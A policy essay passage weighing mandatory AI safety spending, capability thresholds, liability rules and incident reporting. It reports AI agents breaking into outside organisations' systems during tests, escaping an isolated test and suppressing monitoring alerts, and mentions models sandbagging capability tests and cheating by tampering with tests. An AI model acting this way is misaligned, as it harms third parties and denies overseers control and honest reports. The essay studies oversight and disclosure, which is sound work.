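But a cap is meant to make the period longer. Over 30 months, a risk of 1% a month would add up to about 60%, and the limit would have to be nearer 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. A government that set only a monthly limit could therefore allow far more risk than it intended. The group adds that 1% is an average, and that it would set the monthly maximum above 1% because it expects less risk early on and more later.

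The group also thinks a cap would be harder to run than compute minimums. It would need competent assessors to quantify the risk, and METR's existing report on the risks at frontier developers doesn't do that. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. An early sign, such as a chief executive who can no longer turn off the company's data centre, is vague, while a late one, such as a billion deaths, might come after the government had lost the power to intervene.

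Companies would also put pressure on the assessors. Suppose three of them estimate the monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. The average is 1.2%, so the company fails. If it persuades the third assessor to lower the estimate to 2%, the average falls to 0.9% and the company passes. Nobody could prove that the new estimate was wrong. The group fears that a badly run cap would crowd out rules that are harder to game.

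Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that auditors could limit the error in measuring compute shares to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat, but they would need stronger checks than the companies' own logs. Nobody can give a similar margin of error for the estimated chance of an AI takeover, because there are no past takeovers to compare it with. AI Futures Project would start with the simpler rules and move to a risk cap when assessors were ready, which seems sensible.

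### Thresholds for what a model can do

Another reason to doubt that spending is enough is that even a well-funded safety team may fall behind if models improve fast enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must also slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed this in November with five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block its training, use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur). Every frontier developer would have to give embedded evaluators access similar to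 an employee's. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve future models.

The fifth principle would stop companies from training or deploying models that passed certain capability thresholds unless their safeguards had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute and would have a qualified agency set the thresholds, but proposes no values. An agency might decide, for instance, that a model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus needs safeguards that expert attackers can't defeat in 1,000 hours. A company that couldn't build them would have to stop, however much it had spent.

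The thresholds would depend on tests, and a company might train its model to do badly on them. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden abilities appeared. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries more about enforcement. He points out that the major developers already test their models, and that a company could game a required risk report. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one as its real policy.

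Anthropic's own draft bill, which it had shown to lawmakers by October, sets a much narrower test. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reported that the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Such a rule might prevent a disaster at the last moment, but it gives a company little reason to start safety research years earlier.

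Other critics think even Amodei's November principles are too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would also pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

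A threshold sets the point at which companies should stop, but it doesn't make anyone do the research that would let them continue safely. Each developer might wait for a rival to do that research. Similarly, a 60-day wait gives people time to study a model but doesn't require them to. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects when it delayed its next training run. Supporters of minimum spending can therefore accept thresholds and still want a law that funds the work.

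### A duty of care

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill based on a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Under the bill, the government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

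When people sue over accidents, courts already apply a duty of care, asking what a reasonable company would have done in the circumstances. That standard can rise as better safeguards appear, so it suits a fast-moving technology better than a minimum spending percentage that Congress has to revise. It also lets a company spend less if its products are less dangerous.

The drawback is that judges may look to the rest of the industry to decide what is reasonable. If every developer spends 3% of its budget on safety, 3% may look like normal care. Courts don't have to accept that standard. In 1932, American judges held the owners of two tugs liable for not supplying working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most tug owners didn't supply them either. But a similar ruling against an AI company might take years. A minimum share would give courts a starting point that the industry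 hadn't set itself, provided Congress made clear that meeting the minimum didn't prove reasonable care.

The senators had not published the text of their bill by mid-September, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to run them. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that disagreements over how far the bill should go had already resurfaced.

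### The White House's position

President Donald Trump, the best-placed opponent of new mandates, called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", according to Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported that in September he conceded that AI needs some regulation, offered no specifics and blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces". He prefers voluntary safeguards, such as the accord he signed with AI companies that month.

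His administration has opposed much lighter rules than a spending minimum. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

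The November midterms gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That is too few to end a filibuster, which takes 60 senators, or to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. The commentator Bill O'Reilly said he would be surprised if Trump vetoed AI legislation, but this is only his guess (IBTimes UK, *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI*, 2026).

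### Competition with China

Trump's main argument is that "whoever wins with AI wins", and that winning would itself help deal with the risks. Chips that American companies must use for safety research can't also be used to make their models more capable, and Chinese companies would be under no such rule. If China took the lead, American safety rules would not control the world's most powerful systems.

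A small obligation would use up the American lead slowly. If a rule moved a tenth of capabilities compute to safety and progress slowed by a tenth, American companies would lose a little over a month of progress a year. A six-month lead would then last about five years if China kept up its pace.

Amodei would protect the lead in other ways. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to stop users in China from accessing data centres remotely, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He argues that this would let American companies develop their models more carefully. The controls would work only if officials enforced them. Until the Commerce Department acted in November, Chinese developers could rent computing power on restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

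The administration has also been willing to let China buy advanced chips. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, that none had shipped, and that Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips. Those approvals are hard to defend if the race is so close that American companies can't spare a few percent of their compute for safety.

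Racing may not even preserve America's lead over China. AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out government hackers, so China could steal a powerful model soon after an American company built it. If companies slowed down and used the time to improve security, they might end up further ahead. The group also hopes China would adopt similar rules because it wants safe AI too, but American policy shouldn't depend on that.

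### Rules that favour the largest firms

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Large companies can afford the lawyers. If complying with a safety law cost every company $50 million, for example, that would be 0.5% of a $10 billion research budget but 10% of a $500 million one.

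Drafters usually exempt small companies, but the exemption may not last. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that thresholds can become too broad over time. Ball warned in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that they may then cover firms that lack the means to comply.

Supporters of a minimum share can reply that the required amount grows with the company, so the objection applies more to audits and paperwork, which have more of the fixed costs that hurt small firms. But a minimum share can still favour an established company. If a large developer already spends 12% of its budget on safety, a 10% rule costs it almost nothing, while a challenger that spends 4% has to raise its share to 10%. The law could reduce this advantage by phasing in the requirement as a company grows.

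Suspicion of large companies can also be a reason to support fixed budgets. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't want Amodei to decide how fast the industry moves. But he thinks an unregulated race for customers and investment would be worse. He objects to companies regulating themselves, so he might prefer a budget that legislators set and outsiders check to a company's own promise.

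### Government misuse

Le Pogam also complained that Amodei says a great deal about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who could shut it down. If the government had the power to block models, it could use that power against a company it disliked, or threaten to use it to extract favours.

Anthropic's recent experience shows why developers might worry. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government may have had good reasons, but it was able to act even though Congress had not passed a federal AI law.

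A carefully written law could give companies more protection than they have now. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts noted that the draft would forbid every other agency from suspending one. The danger of misuse by officials is also a weaker argument against a minimum spending share than against a risk cap, because the share leaves them less discretion.

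### Tax credits for safety research

Opponents of mandates could still support the 25% tax credit for safety research that ARI proposes in *AI Security Tax Incentive*. The Treasury and the tax authorities would run the scheme, and the credit would expire after ten years so that Congress could review it.

A credit doesn't force a developer to spend money on research it considers useless, and doesn't require a new regulator. But the government would still have to decide what counts as safety research.

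Only companies that increase their spending from one year to the next would qualify for the credit, so that they couldn't claim it for work they would have done anyway. But a company that spends $150 million every year would get nothing after the first year, while one that alternates between $100 million and $200 million would qualify every other year despite spending the same on average. Congress could fix this by comparing each year's spending with the average of the previous few years.

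A stronger objection from supporters of a mandate is that a credit may do little for companies that lose money. A developer with no taxable profit owes no corporate income tax, so it would gain nothing from the credit unless the government paid it in cash or let the company save it for later. As the Ash and Birch example showed, even a profitable company might earn more by cutting its safety spending than by keeping it and claiming the credit. A credit could work well alongside a minimum, by paying companies to do more than the law requires.

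### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Ball would offer developers legal protection instead of money. The government would authorise several private bodies, each with its own methods, to certify that a developer met a high standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for damages) over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

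Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt fast enough, since developers update their models almost weekly. Competing certifiers could try different approaches, and the government could learn which worked. He also proposes safeguards against a race to the bottom, which is a danger if a developer can choose the most lenient certifier.

How many developers joined would depend on how much they feared lawsuits. A company that expected misuse claims to cost it $300 million a year would join if certification cost $100 million. If courts rarely blamed developers for what their customers did, the company might expect claims of only $20 million, and it would stay out. A start-up with little money would also gain little from the legal protection, because it couldn't pay a large claim anyway.

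Amodei opposes this bargain. He wrote in November that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect a company from liability, and that the country needs both regulation and lawsuits. Under Ball's plan, if a criminal used a certified model to steal someone's savings, the victim might get nothing from the model's developer. A minimum share would not change the victim's rights. The protection would also be narrower than it sounds, since it presumably wouldn't have covered the 2026 attacks on outside companies, in which the developers' own agents did the damage during tests and no customer had misused them.

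### Waiting for a danger threshold

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, takes a position between the two camps. In its recommendations, Fist and colleagues propose that the government wait until a company's automated research passes a risk threshold before steering the research towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

They aren't certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, partly because the government might do it badly. They therefore want policies that would cost little if the danger never arrived and wouldn't put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. A 10% minimum wouldn't meet the first condition, because a company with a research budget of $10 billion would have to spend $1 billion a year on safety whether or not its work was dangerous.

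Supporters of a minimum would say that waiting delays research. If a company reaches the threshold in three years, it will have saved $3 billion, but it may need the results of work it should have begun at the start. AI Futures Project also warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached a dangerous milestone, it may already have passed a worse one. This is a good argument for a small minimum now, but not for the group's full 25%.

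The government would also need to know when a company had passed the threshold. Fist and colleagues would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, but disclosing how much research they had automated would be largely voluntary. A company close to the threshold would have a reason not to disclose this. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, which may help close this gap.

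## Can safety spending, staff and incidents be counted?

Companies know how many chips they run and for how long. Working out how much of that computing time went to safety is much harder, because a lot of the work that makes AI systems safer also makes them better products.

### Work that does both

In 2022, OpenAI researchers led by Long Ouyang described how they trained the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts, and the researchers trained the model to produce the kind of answer that people ranked highly. They called this alignment, and the model became more truthful and far more useful. Testers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI built ChatGPT with much the same method later that year. If a rule had required OpenAI to spend a minimum share on safety,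 the company could honestly have counted the research behind its most successful product as safety spending. Compute would also have been a poor measure of the project's importance, since training the largest version took less than 2% of the compute used to train the original GPT-3.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, can also help improve a model's performance, although it looks more like pure safety research because it might reveal that a model is hiding something. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", small parts of a model that spot a pattern earlier in a text and continue it. Later that year, a group including Stanford researchers used tests based on that finding to help design a language model that generated text faster than the standard kind.

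Monitoring also serves both safety and product quality. It can stop an AI agent from attacking an outside company, and it can catch a model that cheats during training, for instance by tampering with the tests its code is supposed to pass. A model that learns to cheat is both more dangerous and a worse product.

Ren and colleagues tried to measure this overlap in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of dozens of models a general capability score based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely that score correlated with the models' results on safety tests. The correlation was strong for several popular safety tests, including one of truthfulness. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by training a bigger model. But on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

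Their method could be used to judge results. If a new model scores 10 points higher on a truthfulness test, and its general capability alone would predict a rise of 9, only 1 point is progress on safety. The method is less useful for budgets, because an auditor has to classify an experiment before its results are known. If legislators listed the topics that count as safety, companies would move capabilities projects under those headings. Asking what each project was for won't work either if projects are often meant to improve both safety and capabilities.

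### How to count a tie

Anthropic had to decide how to count its own safety work when it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. When compute served safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities.

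How a company counts shared work could affect its reported safety share more than how much safety work it does. Suppose a company used 6 of every 100 units of compute mainly for safety, 20 for safety and capabilities equally, and 74 for capabilities. It would report 6% under Anthropic's convention, 16% if it counted half of the shared work as safety, and 26% if it counted all of it. Anthropic chose the convention that gives the lowest figure, but a company with a legal minimum to meet would choose the one that gives the highest, so the law would have to specify which to use.

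Journalists interpreted a second figure in the same post differently. Soni reported that safety's share rose to 12% for research carried out by AI itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gave 12% as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of any kind. Bloomberg's reporter wrote that between 6% and 12% of computing resources, depending on the type of research, went to "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Soni's version is probably right, since Ghaffary's range fits it and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* gives the same interpretation. A law will need very careful definitions, because even a percentage that a company published voluntarily, with an explanation, left readers unsure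 what it was a percentage of.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautioned that safety's share of compute doesn't represent its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. One week is a short sample. A big training run that started that week would lower safety's share, and a company that knew in advance which week an auditor would choose could delay its safety experiments until then.

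OpenAI's promise of compute to Jan Leike's safety team became ambiguous in a different way. In July 2023 it pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Fortune (2024) reported that five people familiar with the team's work supported Leike's complaint that it had too little compute. In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the pledge as covering safety efforts "across the entire company", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. If a company had 100 chips at the time of the pledge and 1,000 a year later, the first wording would give 20 chips to one team. The second might mean 200 chips, but the company could use them all to make its products safer and give that team none.

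### Publishing the work instead of judging it

The publication rule in AI Futures Project's plan is meant to avoid these distinctions. A company could run anything on its safety compute if it published the results of every job and, by default, the code. Mislabelled capabilities research would then help the company's competitors too.

Companies could get advance approval to keep some code private, such as code that reveals their models' architecture. A safety researcher who wanted to withhold anything else would have to appeal to an outside auditor, who would decide case by case and could see the complete records of what had run. The auditor would have instructions to make sure that any progress in capabilities was published. Publication would also let rivals and academics check the work, and they would soon notice if a company's "safety research" was really a faster way to train models.

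Publication removes most of the reward for mislabelling other research as safety work, but perhaps not enough of it, because a company with a minimum to meet has to spend the compute on something. Suppose it has $50 million of safety compute to use, and a new training trick would earn it $200 million if kept secret but only $20 million once every rival had it. No company would normally spend $50 million to earn $20 million. Under a minimum, however, it must spend the $50 million either way, so a company that cares only about profit would still prefer the trick to genuine safety research that earns it $5 million. This remaining incentive to mislabel is a good reason to start with a low percentage, as the group suggests.

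The group admits that publication could also make the research less useful. A company may not want safety researchers to experiment on its newest code and algorithms if publishing the results would reveal them. The researchers might then have to work with an older or simplified system, and a monitor that works well on that system could fail on the real one.

More exceptions would make the research more realistic but the rule easier to abuse. A company would want to hide an advance such as a better architecture, so an auditor would have to decide whether a redacted section contained capabilities progress. The rule was meant to avoid that judgement, although the auditor would have to make it only for redacted sections. The law would also need exceptions for results that nobody should publish, such as dangerous biological instructions that a model produced in a test. Monitoring code is also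 a difficult case, because an attacker could study it to find a way around the monitoring.

OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, signed in November 2026, offer some precedent for handling such disputes. The assessors can get access to unreleased versions of models, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions (thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. An auditor of safety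 compute could use a similar rule to show readers where a company had withheld information.

Chinese companies could also read the published research. AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish only safety research under a purely American scheme, though it has recommended publishing all AI research under an international agreement. It notes that the loss from publishing depends on whether Chinese companies would have stolen the secrets anyway.

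The group considers one alternative competitive with its own rule. Companies would keep their safety research private, and auditors would check that the compute really went to safety and estimate how much a company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its own models. Officials would raise the minimum to offset those gains. If they wanted 10% of compute to go to safety work that didn't help capabilities, and auditors judged that a fifth of the safety work did help, they would set the minimum at 12.5%. Researchers could then work on the company's real systems, but the rule would rely heavily on the auditors' estimates. Publication is the better choice for a new regulator with few experts, at least while the percentage is small.

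### What companies have said about spending

In OpenAI's most widely reported figure, its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI is not giving a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment, although the article's headline has AI companies devoting 20% of their resources to alignment problems. The extra compute varies with the job and is needed when OpenAI trains its strongest models with reinforcement learning or tests them with tools, and whenever it runs its Astra model.

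Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute and monitors 40 of them. If monitoring uses 20% as much compute as the work it covers, it adds 8 units, or about 7% of the new total of 108. If the law counted monitoring as safety research, the company would meet a 5% minimum without running any experiments. Monitoring is valuable, and a law could require it separately, but a company that can't run its agents without it would have bought it anyway.

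Counting the cost of cleaning up after accidents as safety spending would raise a similar problem, because a company could get closer to its minimum by having an accident. In one case, outside experts estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune (2026).

Altman also said "We've shifted a lot of compute" in an interview about slowing down training that thezvi quoted, but "a lot" is too vague to check. By contrast, OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project in Britain is a precise sum that the recipient can confirm. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* adds that OpenAI has no influence over which projects get the money. Gifts like this are the easiest safety spending to verify, but they are no guide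 to the much larger budgets inside companies.

Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing gave no figure for safety research and said the returns on it were unclear, The Indian Express reported. The later public filing put computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If safety had taken 6% of that, it would have cost about $540 million. The true cost of safety computing was probably well below this, because the 6% applies only to research and the $8.95 billion includes the cost of serving customers. Salaries would be an additional cost.

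A company has reasons to overstate its safety spending to the public and understate it to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi argues that the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. But companies that mislead investors in a prospectus risk lawsuits, so a required line for safety spending in their audited accounts would be more trustworthy than a blog post. Accountants would still need a definition of safety before they could check the figure.

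### What companies have said about staff

Anthropic moved dozens of employees to safety projects, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and then moved more than 100 others in late 2026. Mathur reported that the second group included some senior technical leaders and that the projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. This is probably a serious effort, since a company competing with other developers doesn't lightly take people like that off its next model.

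It is still hard to say how serious an effort to add safety staff is without knowing how many people did this work before. A hundred more would double a staff of 100 but add only 10% to a staff of 1,000. It also matters whether the new staff stay after the next training run begins. Some of them will do security work, which protects the public from thieves who might misuse a model but also protects the company's most valuable property. A law could count security as safety or leave it out, and that choice might change the number of safety staff a lot.

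OpenAI has made its safety staff harder to count. It merged safety and research under one vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety left (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*). A merger like this could give safety researchers more influence over important decisions, or it could make their work harder to find among everyone else's. Counting staff by team name wouldn't show which had happened. An auditor would do better to ask a random sample of employees what they worked on last month and check the answers against their code and documents.

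Records of refused requests for computing power would also be useful. OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). An auditor could compare what safety researchers asked for with what they got. That comparison would have shown the shortage on Leike's team long before he resigned.

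The table shows why none of these disclosures can be set against another to rank the companies.

| Disclosure | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Research compute in one week | Salaries; work that served both purposes equally; other weeks |
| Anthropic, more than 100 people | Employees who changed jobs | Number already in safety; total staff; how long they will stay |
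| OpenAI, about 20% | Extra compute on monitored work | How much work OpenAI monitors; all other safety work |
| OpenAI, $7.5 million | A gift to an outside fund | Spending inside the company |

Even two figures in the same unit might not be comparable if one company counted security or shared work and the other didn't. Independent indexes don't solve this. For the July 2025 edition of the best known, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded companies using public documents and a questionnaire that companies could decline to answer. Anthropic received the highest mark, a C+. Grades based on these sources can show whether a company has written a safety plan, but not how many people or chips it has assigned to that plan.

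### Which incidents companies must report

The law has to say how serious an event must be to count as an incident, even though incidents seem easier to count than hours of research because an event either happened or didn't. The table compares four sets of rules, one of which, the FRONTIER Act, is still a bill.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Secrecy |
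|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records requests; the state publishes an anonymised yearly summary |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office publishes a yearly report |
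| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Critical safety incidents, including whether internal use was involved | 72 hours | Federal government | Separate reports on the risks of internal use are confidential |

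The deception clause in California's law covers only cases where a model deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

Another federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would go further. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require a report when an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research, even if nothing had gone wrong. This would give the government earlier warning, but companies might have to report every new model, and the regulator would then learn little from each report.

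### The 2026 break-ins

In 2026, AI agents from four developers got into other organisations' systems during tests. The table gives the dates of the main cases, which come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* unless the text below names another source.

| Developer | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
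| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic (three organisations) | From April | By July 30, in a review of 141,000 test runs | July 30 |
| Meta (one company) | Before August 5 | By August 5 | August 5 |
| Google (three companies) | May | By September 18 | September 18, after a newspaper asked |

OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates of the Hugging Face attack and of OpenAI's discovery. Anadolu Agency traced Anthropic's misconfigured tests to April in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

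OpenAI disclosed the attack a day after it concluded that its agents were probably responsible, which would meet even the 72-hour deadlines. Google disclosed its incident at least three and a half months after it happened, but might still have met the deadline if it had only just found out. No one outside the company can check this without a date of discovery. OpenAI's date is also disputable, because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A law therefore needs to say whether the deadline runs from when an engineer first becomes suspicious or from when the company reaches a conclusion.

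A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also does nothing about companies that don't look for incidents. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reported that some of the year's break-ins went unnoticed for months. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it.

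The definitions are a bigger problem than the deadlines. The intrusions had no significant consequences as of December, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Most of California's definition requires that somebody gets hurt, which leaves only the clause on deception. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test, and because the test was about hacking, OpenAI couldn't easily claim it was designed to provoke deception. Its lawyers could still dispute whether the escape materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Meta said a configuration error had given its model access to the internet, and a model that attacks the wrong target because of its testers' mistake hasn't necessarily deceived anyone.

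California's law therefore probably didn't require reports on most of these cases, and New York's similar definition wouldn't either. The EU's definition doesn't depend on injury, and its code requires serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days, but a company could argue that guessing a few passwords wasn't serious. A better rule would require a report whenever a developer's model enters someone else's system without permission, whatever the damage, because the next system entered might be a hospital's.

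Outside testers also make incidents harder to count. Meta's model broke out during a test conducted by Irregular, a security start-up, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on three events in October in which agents probed Epoch's website during an evaluation involving another outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The law should make both the tester and the developer responsible for reporting, or each may leave it to the other. Sometimes it is also unclear whose agents were involved. Transluce, a research lab, found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website and noted that their tactics matched those of earlier OpenAI agents, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

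### One incident or seven hundred?

About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which most people would call one incident. Soni reported that OpenAI publicly disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI also told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

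Anthropic's numbers vary even more. Its July review found break-ins at three organisations. In August its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions its agents made, or over 21,000 actions. Another system, which checks what agents have already done, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends the 50 most urgent to a person, IT之家 reported. Depending on how the law defined an incident, Anthropic might have to report three, a couple of hundred a month, or tens of thousands.

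An incident count also means little unless readers know how hard the company looked. If one developer finds ten break-ins in 100,000 test runs and another finds one in 1,000, the second reports fewer break-ins but has ten times the rate. Companies should have to publish the number of runs they reviewed along with what they found.

### Disclosure without a minimum

Publishing these numbers could be useful even if no law ever required companies to spend a fixed share on safety. It would cost them little compared with a quota, and legislators would learn what companies spend now before trying to set a minimum. One company's disclosure can also prompt others to check their own records. ITPro credits the Hugging Face revelations with setting off a wave of similar admissions.

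Google's case is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, since the public heard about the break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal started asking. But companies judged by their published counts have a reason to keep those counts low, and they can do so by defining incidents narrowly or by no longer searching old test runs. An auditor could limit this by searching a random sample of the logs and comparing the results with the company's reports.

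A harder problem is that companies may suffer for reporting honestly. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", a count that came from OpenAI. The suit also cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

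Much of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI's own disclosures, but he also alleges that the company misled the public about its safety and that its lack of transparency hides the true extent of the problem. No court has ruled on these claims. The civil penalties he wants are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of the 80 cases counted as one violation, OpenAI Group would owe $200,000. But he also wants a judge to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works, which could cost far more. Some lawyers at other developers may advise their clients to write less down after seeing OpenAI's disclosures used against it.

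In the United States, pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime. An AI law could similarly stop officials from using a prompt incident report as evidence against the company that filed it, while still letting them prove the same facts from the company's logs. It could also set much heavier penalties for incidents that a company knew about and kept quiet. With both rules in place, a developer would be better off reporting an incident promptly than hiding it.

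## Would a required minimum make AI safer?

The Ash and Birch example assumed that extra safety spending makes a disaster less likely. No law yet requires AI developers to spend a minimum amount on safety, so any evidence on this is indirect.

### A race in which safety uses up compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a mathematical model of companies racing to develop a powerful AI system. Each company decides how much compute to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. Two formulas turn the compute into results:

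performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

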